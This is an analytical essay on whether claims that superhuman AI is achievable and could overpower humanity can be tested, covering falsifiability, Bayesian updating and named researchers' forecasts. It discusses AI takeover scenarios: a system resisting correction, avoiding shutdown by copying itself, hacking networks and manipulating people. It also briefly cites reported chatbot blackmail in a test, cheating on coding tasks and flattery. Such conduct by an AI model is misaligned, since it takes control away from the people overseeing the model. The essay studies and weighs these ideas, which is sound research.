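# What evidence could refute the claims that superhuman AI is achievable and could overpower humanity

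## The two premises and what could count against them

Some researchers and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently end human control of the future. They mostly worry about systems that do not yet exist, which would outperform people at almost all mental tasks and pursue goals their makers did not intend. Critics reply that nobody will build such machines, that people would stop them in time, or that the subject draws attention away from harms AI does now. The first two replies dispute what machines can do, so observation should bear on them, while the third concerns priorities.

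*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of the usual argument. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do, and almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. An AI that can improve itself may far surpass human intelligence. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists, and it prevails because it plans, persuades and finds weaknesses better than they do.

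That story depends on two claims about capability. The feasibility premise is that people can build AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The takeover premise is that such AI, as one system or as many copies, could overpower humanity even if people resisted. A proponent thinks both are likely, and a sceptic doubts at least one. The claim that such an AI would want to harm anyone is separate and has its own evidence.

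Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will be possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that plans with an understanding of the value of power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build it; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power in damaging ways; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Premise (1) is weaker than the claim that superhuman AI is achievable, since it requires superiority only at "some set of tasks". Premise (5) is stronger than the claim that AI could overpower humanity,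 since it says that this will happen, given the earlier premises. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply, and halving the figure for (5) halves the overall probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith put that probability at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% a year later.

### How strong a feasibility claim

The claim that people can build AI far above human ability may mean only that nothing in nature forbids it. Carlsmith supports this weak version by comparing hardware. A brain has to fit in a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip runs at roughly two billion cycles a second. He concludes that systems free of the brain's constraints could very likely reason and learn much better than people do. Clock speed is not intelligence, so the comparison doesn't prove the claim, but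 it is a reasonable ground for belief. Because the claim sets no deadline, a disappointing year for AI companies doesn't weaken it. Only an argument that some limit applies to every possible machine would seriously weaken it.

A stronger version of the claim is that foreseeable methods, such as training ever larger neural networks with more data and computing power, will produce superhuman AI. A year of disappointing progress would be some evidence against this version. But "foreseeable" is vague, so when one method stalls, a proponent can say that the next variation was foreseeable all along. Specifying the method and budget in advance prevents this, but few people do.

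The boldest claim is that such AI is likely by a given date, and only claims with a date can fail outright. Carlsmith says he chose 2070 to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims "falsified or confirmed". But his premise is that building the systems will be *possible* by 2070, and if governments had banned them in the meantime, people in 2070 could still argue about whether it was. Predicting that somebody will have built one by 2070 would avoid this problem, but it would mix what people can do with what they choose to do. If a forecaster gives the event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen by the date, she is not refuted, because she allowed for that, but she loses confidence in whatever led her to 70%.

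### Why failures do not refute

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must be open to refutation, drew a distinction between universal claims and claims that something exists that applies directly here. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates, a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't refute "unicorns exist", because there could be one somewhere else.

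The claim that superhuman AI is achievable, if it gives no date, has the same logical form as the claim that unicorns exist. No finite number of failures can refute it, because engineers can always try another design. The sceptic's claim that nobody will ever build such a machine has the same form as the claim that all swans are white. One working machine would refute it, but no number of failures would prove it. An undated dispute over feasibility can therefore be settled only in the proponent's favour, whichever side is right. This follows from the logical form of the two claims and is not evidence for the proponent.

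The takeover premise has the same form. The premise is that some route to victory exists, so ruling out one route leaves the others open. Only a successful takeover would confirm it beyond dispute, and that evidence would come too late to help prevent the takeover.

Popper thought that a claim could be meaningful without being testable, and that it could become testable later. Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun at first made no predictions that could have proved it wrong, but later astronomers found some. A sceptic can therefore reasonably ask a proponent for a set of predictions attached to the premise. The next problem concerns the link between those predictions and the premise.

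Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing in the early twentieth century, pointed out that nobody tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his best-known example. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment showed the reverse, and many physicists concluded that the particle theory was false. Duhem replied that the experiment counted against a whole system of optics, and that a determined physicist could have kept the particles and changed another part of the system.

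Suppose an evaluator asks an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) to run a small online shop for a month, and the agent goes bankrupt. AI of this kind may be unable to do sustained work, or the evaluator may have given the agent no way to store notes, set a budget too small for anyone to turn a profit, or used a model well behind the best one available. Sceptics can likewise attribute an agent's success to answers that leaked into its training data, or to a test that was easier than it looked.

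Some of these rescues are legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Popper's rule was that a rescue is acceptable if it yields new predictions that could fail, and even Vulcan met that standard. "The agent went bankrupt because it could not keep notes" passes because it implies that the same model will do better with a notebook. "A later model will manage it" fails because it gives no date. "The answers leaked" passes if the sceptic agrees to consider results on fresh questions.

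### Evidence by degrees

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that claims of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable speculation. This is logically correct for the premises that give no date, but a claim that no observation can refute may still lose most of its credibility. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* illustrates this with unicorns. An observation is evidence against a hypothesis if it is less probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, somebody would very probably have met one. The fact that nobody has is about 100 times more probable if unicorns do not exist. This figure is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. An observation with a ratio near 1 is nearly worthless as evidence, however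 striking it may be.

Take somebody who is 60% confident in a premise and proposes a test. She thinks an AI system will pass with probability 0.7 if the premise is true and 0.2 if it is false. She should expect a pass half the time:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

If the system passes, her confidence becomes the share of that 0.50 that comes from the premise being true, 0.42 / 0.50 = 84%. The probability that it fails is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50, and in that case her confidence becomes 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%. Since she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, her average confidence after the test is (84% + 36%) / 2 = 60%, the same as before it.

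The average comes out at 60% whatever numbers she puts in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents, derives this rule, known in probability textbooks as the law of total expectation, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If passing a test would raise someone's confidence, failing it must lower it. His example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their judges' reasoning in 1631. The judges took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Someone watching a single trial would have seen only one of these inferences and might have found it plausible, which is why Yudkowsky thinks scientists write down their predictions beforehand. A prediction of this kind is a pre-stated condition,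 meaning an observation that a person names before anyone can check it and says would change their confidence.

The rule applies to the size of the two changes as well as their direction. If there is a small chance that confidence will rise a lot, there must be a large chance that it will fall a little. A proponent who says that success on a certain task would be alarming but failure would mean nothing cannot be strictly right, but can be nearly right if they thought success very unlikely. Each row of the table starts from 60% confidence.

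| Test | Chance of a pass if the premise is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70% | 20% | 84% | 36% |
| Very easy test | 95% | 90% | 61% | 43% |
| Very hard test | 10% | 1% | 94% | 58% |
| The example, with a set-up that is broken half the time | 35% | 10% | 84% | 52% |

A failure on the very hard test subtracts two points, because nearly everyone expected it. When sceptics cite today's systems failing at tasks far beyond them, their evidence usually belongs in that row. When proponents cite passes on easy tests, their evidence belongs in the row above, where a pass adds only one point.

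The last row shows Duhem's problem. If half of all attempts fail because of a faulty set-up, whatever the AI's ability, a pass is as strong evidence as before, but a failure lowers confidence only to 52%. Failures in AI testing are therefore often weaker evidence than successes. Checking the set-up separately solves this, for example by having a skilled person attempt the task with the same tools. Repeating the test also helps if the attempts are independent. Three failures on the original test would lower confidence from 60% to about 7%, which would not refute the claim but would change most people's plans. Three failures from the same broken set-up count as roughly one. Years in which an expected machine does not arrive lower confidence in the same way, by an amount that depends on how soon it was expected.

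The same observation can also have a different likelihood ratio for each version of the feasibility premise. A long stall in AI progress is nearly as probable if superhuman machines are possible as if they are not, so it is only weak evidence against the claim that they are possible in principle. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that present methods can produce them.

### Winning by definition

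This arithmetic needs a premise that makes some observations less probable than others. The takeover premise no longer does that if "superintelligence", the usual word for AI far above human level, comes to mean any AI that would overpower humanity.

The slide is easiest to see in replies to what Swoboda and colleagues call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, in which sceptics say that a dangerous AI would have to get past several points where people could stop it. People could decline to build it, as the psychologist Steven Pinker recommends. It would need people for electricity and chips, as Blake Richards and colleagues point out, until the whole economy ran without human labour. Someone would have to give it access to weapons. And people could switch it off, as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016, though he has since voiced worries of his own, mainly about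 misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues find every checkpoint after the machine exists unconvincing because, they argue, sceptics "underestimate the capabilities of a superintelligence". They cite Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". They say such an intellect could make money on financial markets, sway opinion with persuasive content, break into military networks through unknown software flaws, and keep copies of itself in so many places that no shutdown would reach them all.

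Any of these may be true, but none follows from the definition of superintelligence, which concerns cognitive performance. Whether superhuman persuasion moves enough people, or whether a weapons system has a flaw that anyone can reach from outside, depends on people and on weapons systems. Swoboda and colleagues do hedge with "likely" and "could", and they judge the earliest checkpoint, not building superintelligence, on observable grounds, such as the fact that no leading lab joined the pause in AI development proposed in a 2023 open letter. Their judgments of the later checkpoints, though, rest largely on the definition. If the reply to every proposed safeguard is that a superintelligence would get round it, no fact about safeguards can lower confidence in the takeover premise, and the premise has become a tautology.

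Defining a superintelligence as something that would beat all human safeguards helps a proponent less than it appears to, because it moves the uncertainty from whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity to whether people can build one. An AI that merely outperforms every scientist and strategist would no longer be enough to establish the feasibility premise.

Other works draw different conclusions from the definition in a similar way. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence. It argues that a person who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise calls superintelligence "by definition unpredictable by us". The proof is weak, since predicting someone's choice in one situation does not require matching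 them in all situations. Even a sound proof would be little evidence about takeover. A club player with a king and queen against a bare king beats the strongest chess program without foreseeing any of its replies, because the outcome depends on the pieces as well as the players.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) is more careful. It assumes agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and takes no position on whether they are realistic, which makes clear that its conclusions hold only if such agents are possible.

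Bostrom's definition is usable as long as "virtually all" is not read as "all". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adopts the same wording and describes a superintelligence that fails to exceed humans in three of 20 domains. It is an open question whether people could defend themselves in those three. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, finds the definition too vague and thinks that narrower, specified tasks make the risk easier to assess. Carlsmith's wording is better for this purpose. By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and he expressly excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". Whether a more intelligent system would get its way against opposition is then a separate question, so he can doubt it. He doubts the popular comparison in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they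 are cleverer, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

To keep the takeover premise testable, a definition of superhuman AI should list abilities and score each one without reference to a conflict with humanity. Military strategy can be on the list if it is scored in war games between equal forces, but not if it is defined as being able to defeat the world's armies. The takeover premise is then that an AI with those scores, starting with specified resources, would prevail against people with specified defences, who may have AI of their own.

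A proponent can object that no such AI exists, and that both sides expect weaker systems to fail to overpower anyone. That is fair, so a single failed attack belongs in the row of the very hard test. How results change as ability grows is more informative. The takeover premise becomes more probable if each gain in skill helps an attacker about as much as the last, or more. It becomes less probable if the benefit shrinks while skill scores keep rising, or if defenders gain faster from the same tools.

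## What proponents and sceptics have said would change their minds

Proponents and sceptics have published many forecasts about AI but have seldom said what they would conclude if a forecast failed. When they have, it has usually been about how soon superhuman AI will arrive. They have less often said what would change their minds about whether such AI could overpower humanity, and the clearest statements on that come from sceptics.

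### Waiting for a sign

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no sign short of artificial general intelligence itself (AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability) will persuade everyone that AGI is close. He cites a 1968 psychology experiment in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Five of the eight groups did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students reacted 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks the students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects every advance in AI to be like the smoke, a sign that people can explain away.

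Yudkowsky cites two pioneers who underestimated how close they were to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that a prediction of "fifty years" feels the same to the person making it whether the true answer is fifty or two. Because he picked cases in which the breakthrough came, they don't show how often such pessimism was right.

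On this view, a proponent can name little evidence in advance that would change their mind. Yudkowsky allows that another AI winter, a slump in funding and interest like those that followed earlier disappointments, would mean AGI was further off, though nobody would know by how much. This is a loose test, and it applies only to the version of the feasibility premise that includes a date. He also describes what he learned from events after they happened. He thinks Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 mainly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, used more general methods, and its success left him more impressed with those methods and less impressed with the human brain. By the rule he derived, years of failure at Go would have had to move him the other way.

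Yudkowsky thinks leading researchers are waiting until they can see how to build AGI with the tools they have, until their own work stops feeling difficult, or until an AI seems smart to them in conversation. He wrote that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. A reader later commented under his essay that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation, and asked whether it was therefore an AGI. Most researchers did not conclude that it was, so Yudkowsky was wrong about that sign, though he correctly expected people to argue over it.

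### Forecasts with numbers

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains forecasts, but nobody seems to have pointed out a passage where he says in advance what would change his mind about either claim. For example, he wrote that Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade. It took two years, but he had not said what an early or late result would mean.

Some readers complain that the book describes so many routes to superintelligence that ruling one out leaves the rest open. Having many routes makes the argument harder to weaken, but evidence can still weaken it. If there are three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Evidence that cuts one route's chance to 5% lowers the total to 53%, and evidence that cuts all three to 5% lowers it to 14%. A reader can do this for any finite list, provided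 that the author doesn't add a new route each time one is ruled out.

The clearest test on record came from a disagreement between two proponents, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. In 2021 and 2022 they estimated the probability that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did, from 25% to about 40%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

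Yudkowsky had given the AI systems at least a 16% chance of succeeding and Christiano had given them 8%, so the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is at least 2. Someone undecided between the two men should have moved from 50% to about 67% for Yudkowsky. If the systems had failed, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only about 92/84, or 1.1. Both men already thought superhuman AI was achievable, so the result mostly affects when they should expect it. It has no bearing on whether such a machine would win a conflict with humanity. A sceptic who believed that olympiad problems need an insight no neural network can have should have changed their mind more than either man, but few sceptics had committed to that view beforehand.

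*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, makes many more checkable predictions. It describes a fictional American company whose AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems deceive their makers and take over. Early in 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that the measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were on track. If that pace held, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 49, and superhuman AI would arrive in spring 2029. The slower pace is evidence against the original date but only weak evidence against the method, since progress at two-thirds of the predicted speed would still be very fast. The takeover ending can't be checked until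 AI systems like those in the scenario exist.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because there could be so many copies. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He did not say that a lower figure would change his mind, but his estimate is one of the few parts of the case for AI takeover that depend on a measurable quantity. The number of copies would be lower if a human-level system needed a great deal of computing to work on each problem.

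### What a low probability commits someone to

People who name no conditions may still have committed themselves to some by stating a probability. Carlsmith works this out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He imagines somebody who is 80% sure that a future model, which he calls GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her figure today must then be

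0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

She can predict that she will probably become more worried, because there is an 80% chance that her estimate will rise by 8 points. But there is also a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

Carlsmith worries that people put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 18% today, because a distant machine doesn't frighten them, and jump to 50% when they meet it. He shows that this can cost them money. Someone who thinks the chance would be 20% if GPT-6 were scary smart should gladly agree that, if it is, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. When the model arrives and she panics, raising her estimate to 50%, she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now thinks is worth $50.

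He found the same mistake in his own report, which gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance that somebody would develop the relevant systems by 2070. Together these figures implied that he would feel about 92% sure that all would be well once he saw such machines. He didn't expect to feel that sure, so he decided that 5% was too low. He knows that this relies on a feeling he only expects to have, and that someone with a fear of flying shouldn't raise her estimate of a crash because she expects to panic on board. He also accepts that if he meets such a machine and finds it less frightening than he expected, his present self is missing something. This partly answers what would change his mind, though only he could say whether it had happened.

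The essay is more useful for a limit on how likely people can think they are to change their minds by a large amount. A person's probability now must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. None of those can be negative, so if they see a chance *q* that their probability will later be *x* times as large, *q* can be at most 1/*x*. A person at 1% must think it at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the chance of catastrophe at one in five million. Thorstad should have seen at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever finding evidence that raised it to 0.2%. Likewise, somebody 99.99% sure of doom must think it at most 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%, because their probability of avoiding doom would have to rise a hundredfold.

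The limit can be used to put numbers on vague demands for evidence. A sceptic might say that he will take the risk seriously once a leading scientific journal publishes the argument. If he thinks publication has a 10% chance of happening and would raise his estimate of the risk above 1%, his estimate today must already be above 0.1%. These examples all concern catastrophe as a whole, which also depends on what an AI would want, but the same limit applies to each capability premise on its own.

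### What sceptics said AI would not do

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a pronoun can be understood only with common sense, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Programs were then getting 50 to 60% right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90%.

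Within months a program reached 70%. The forecast still seems to have held, if narrowly, because models reached about 90% only in 2019, after the two years had run out. Yudkowsky cared more about the silence. He thought anybody able to say what AI can't do in ten years should have a list ready of what it can't do in two. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers as a sign that long forecasts are mostly guesses. Researchers asked when every occupation could be automated gave even odds of it happening within 121 years, while those asked about every task gave even odds within 44. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first group had already given dates for several individual occupations, which may have led them to put the last date later.

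Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more specific example in January 2022. He said that no model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun continued to hold that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. This is consistent, because he had offered the table as an illustration of a wider gap, not as a condition for changing his mind.

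LeCun's reasons for doubting an AI takeover suggest what might change his mind. *Why They Disagree* uses language models to extract the premises behind what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast. In its reconstruction, LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, which would work like spam filters. He also thinks that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that new methods spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. His case would be weaker if one company kept its best methods to itself for several years, or if manipulative systems regularly got past assistants of equal ability.

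That analysis contrasts him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The two agree about what current systems can do, so they are unlikely to disagree about a single test of today's models. They differ over how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test whether AI can learn new rules from a few examples, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That month, OpenAI's o3 model did about as well as people on the first version of his puzzles. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and changed his mind about the method. Consistent with his condition, he still said o3 was not AGI because it failed some very easy tasks. It is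 hard to say when the condition has been met, because somebody can always try to invent another task.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the field, has proposed tests with deadlines. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage most of a short list of tasks by the end of 2029, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

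Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", made the predictions most relevant to takeover. In April 2025 they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at either forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They gave no date, but one clear counterexample would refute either prediction. Proponents whose takeover scenarios rely on foresight or manipulation should be willing to predict such a counterexample.

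The table sets out these commitments. The last column gives the position in October 2026.

| Who and when | Observation named in advance | Premise it bears on | Has it come due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | None found | | |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | An AI winter would mean AGI is further off | Feasibility, by a date | No winter so far |
| Panel of researchers, by 2017 | No dish-handling robot, and no 80–90% on Winograd schemas, within two years | Feasibility, by present methods | Yes. The Winograd forecast held, narrowly |
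| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021–22 | AI able to win olympiad gold by 2025 | Feasibility, by a date | Yes, in July 2025 |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text-only models will not know that objects move with a table | Feasibility, by present methods | Yes. The forecast failed |
| Marcus, 2022 and 2024 | Lists of tasks that AI will not master | Feasibility, by a date | Due at the end of 2029 and 2027 |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Number of copies that the training computers could run (an estimate) | Takeover | Not until human-level AI exists |
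| Carlsmith, 2023 | Whether a future model is "scary smart" (an illustration) | Catastrophe as a whole | He left the term to the reader |
| Chollet, 2024 | Nobody can invent tasks easy for people and hard for AI | Feasibility | No date |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Milestones for each year | Feasibility, by a date | 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI clearly beats trained people at forecasting, or at persuading people against their interests | Feasibility and takeover | No date |
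| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | None in the passages that critics dispute | | |

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

The last row has caused the most argument. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with a long online supplement. That November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They don't ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and no testable ones about earlier systems.

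Most of their essay is about motives. The supplement lists bad behaviour by existing chatbots, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and gross flattery, as evidence that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, and that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a friendly manner proves little, because companies train chatbots to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could make a colleague's home-made cookies look like a poisoning plot. Whoever is right, the dispute doesn't affect what a hostile AI could do.

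The charge barely applies to the claim that superhuman AI is achievable. Barnett and colleagues do not argue that it is impossible, which would be an odd position given their business. They do say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, which is a reason to trust the pair's other forecasts less.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into the time before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and the time after. They write that after that point a superintelligence must never try to, "because it would succeed". Their book illustrates this with a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett and colleagues question why the line should be sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time at similar intermediate levels of power, when people could see what goes wrong and correct it.

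Contests between AI systems and people could show whether AI's power grows gradually with its ability or jumps at a threshold. If it grows gradually, AI systems should begin to win some contests, and the share they win should rise. If there is a sharp threshold, they should lose nearly all of them until late in their development. Neither pattern would refute the premise that AI could overpower humanity. Barnett and colleagues compare AI to people whom genetic engineers make more intelligent over many generations, and they grant that the final generation "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily". They dispute the claim that humanity gets only one try at making AI safe, but they seem to accept that a sufficiently advanced opponent would win.

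### The replies

S.K., a writer on the forum LessWrong who annotated the essay line by line, answers that no known AI can survive independently of people or take over. A model that tried would gain nothing, so the absence of attempts tells us little. That is a fair reply for today's systems, but it has to stop applying at some point. To turn it into a condition for changing their mind, a proponent would have to say which abilities and resources would be enough for an AI to survive independently or take over, and then accept the result if an AI that had them still failed.

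S.K. also says that rejecting Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would require one of three things to be true: ultrapowerful beings are theoretically impossible, it is easy to make them safe by testing weaker ones, or safety carries over easily from one system to the next. The list leaves out the possibility that a hostile superhuman AI could exist and be beaten. Only the first item concerns capability, and it is the hardest to establish. Elsewhere S.K. gives a reason to expect AI to win. A single superintelligent human could not destroy humanity and rebuild civilisation alone, and a group of them would need to communicate and agree on everything, which AI systems would do much better. Well before any AI agent is dangerous, people can observe whether large groups of them can keep to a common plan.

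Readers argued about the threshold again on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues. One thought it less than 0.001% likely that any single agent would become more powerful than everyone else combined in the next ten years. He noted that even Elon Musk's $765 billion equalled only about 0.5% of the value of the world's listed companies. Another replied that early humans were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a further gain in intelligence gave one species control, and that AI, which unlike Musk can copy itself, might pass a similar tipping point. The comparison with Musk leaves out copying, which is central to Karnofsky's argument. But the evolutionary comparison is only one case, and it differs from AI because people can test AI systems as they improve, while other animals couldn't measure human intelligence.

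Yudkowsky responds to demands for earlier predictions by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, and will almost certainly have decayed within the hour. We can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. These examples are sound because physicists have tested the theory of decay and chess programs have won a great many games. But whether all paths lead to AI takeover is the point in dispute. His response also fits poorly with his question to the panel, because if he may be sure of the end without predicting the next two years, a sceptic may be sure that AGI is decades away without predicting them either.

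A better reply is that a prediction tests a view only against another view that implies a different outcome. Some proponents expected general, capable AI within their lifetimes when other people did not, and events have favoured the proponents. But that prediction does not distinguish them from Barnett and colleagues, who also expect very capable AI. These critics' view has passed no test that the proponents' view failed, so the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both. The evidence so far is about as likely under one view as under the other, so neither side should change its view much.

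The lack of a prediction that would separate the two views does not justify extreme confidence in either. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope next month. Someone 99% sure that superhuman AI would defeat humanity, or the reader who put the chance of one dominant agent below 0.001%, needs either a comparable prediction or a very good reason for starting from such an extreme estimate. The lack of a separating prediction is much less of a problem for someone whose estimate is 10% or 30%.

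That reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. A proponent pointed out that he could never enjoy winning an ordinary bet, because money would be worthless to him if AI had either killed everyone or made everyone rich. The sceptic would therefore pay him $1,000 now and get a larger sum back at the end of 2034 if the world was still ordinary. The sceptic estimated that shares growing at 7.5% a year would multiply his money by 1.92 over nine years, and that there was a 25% chance the proponent wouldn't pay, so he needed at least 1.92 / 0.75 = 2.56 times his stake. He asked for three times, in real terms. If the proponent could also earn 7.5%, he should accept only if he thinks the chance of an ordinary world in 2034 is below 1.92 / 3, or 64%. Accepting would show that he expects very powerful AI soon, but not whether he expects people to lose to it, since extinction and abundance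 would both make the debt worthless.

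## Conditions drawn out by structured forecasting studies

Most people who argue in public about superhuman AI have never said what would change their minds, so some researchers have asked them in a structured way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate changed neither group's estimates much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a smaller study that the institute then ran to find out why. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

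### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two other experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who the organisers expected would put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested the first candidates. The labels refer only to forecasts of catastrophe, so a member of the sceptical group could still be sure that superhuman AI was coming.

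Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each joined a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the two months, the sceptics' median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

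Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. At the end, each side wrote down the other side's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out one concerned participant's argument that survival would require many things to go right.

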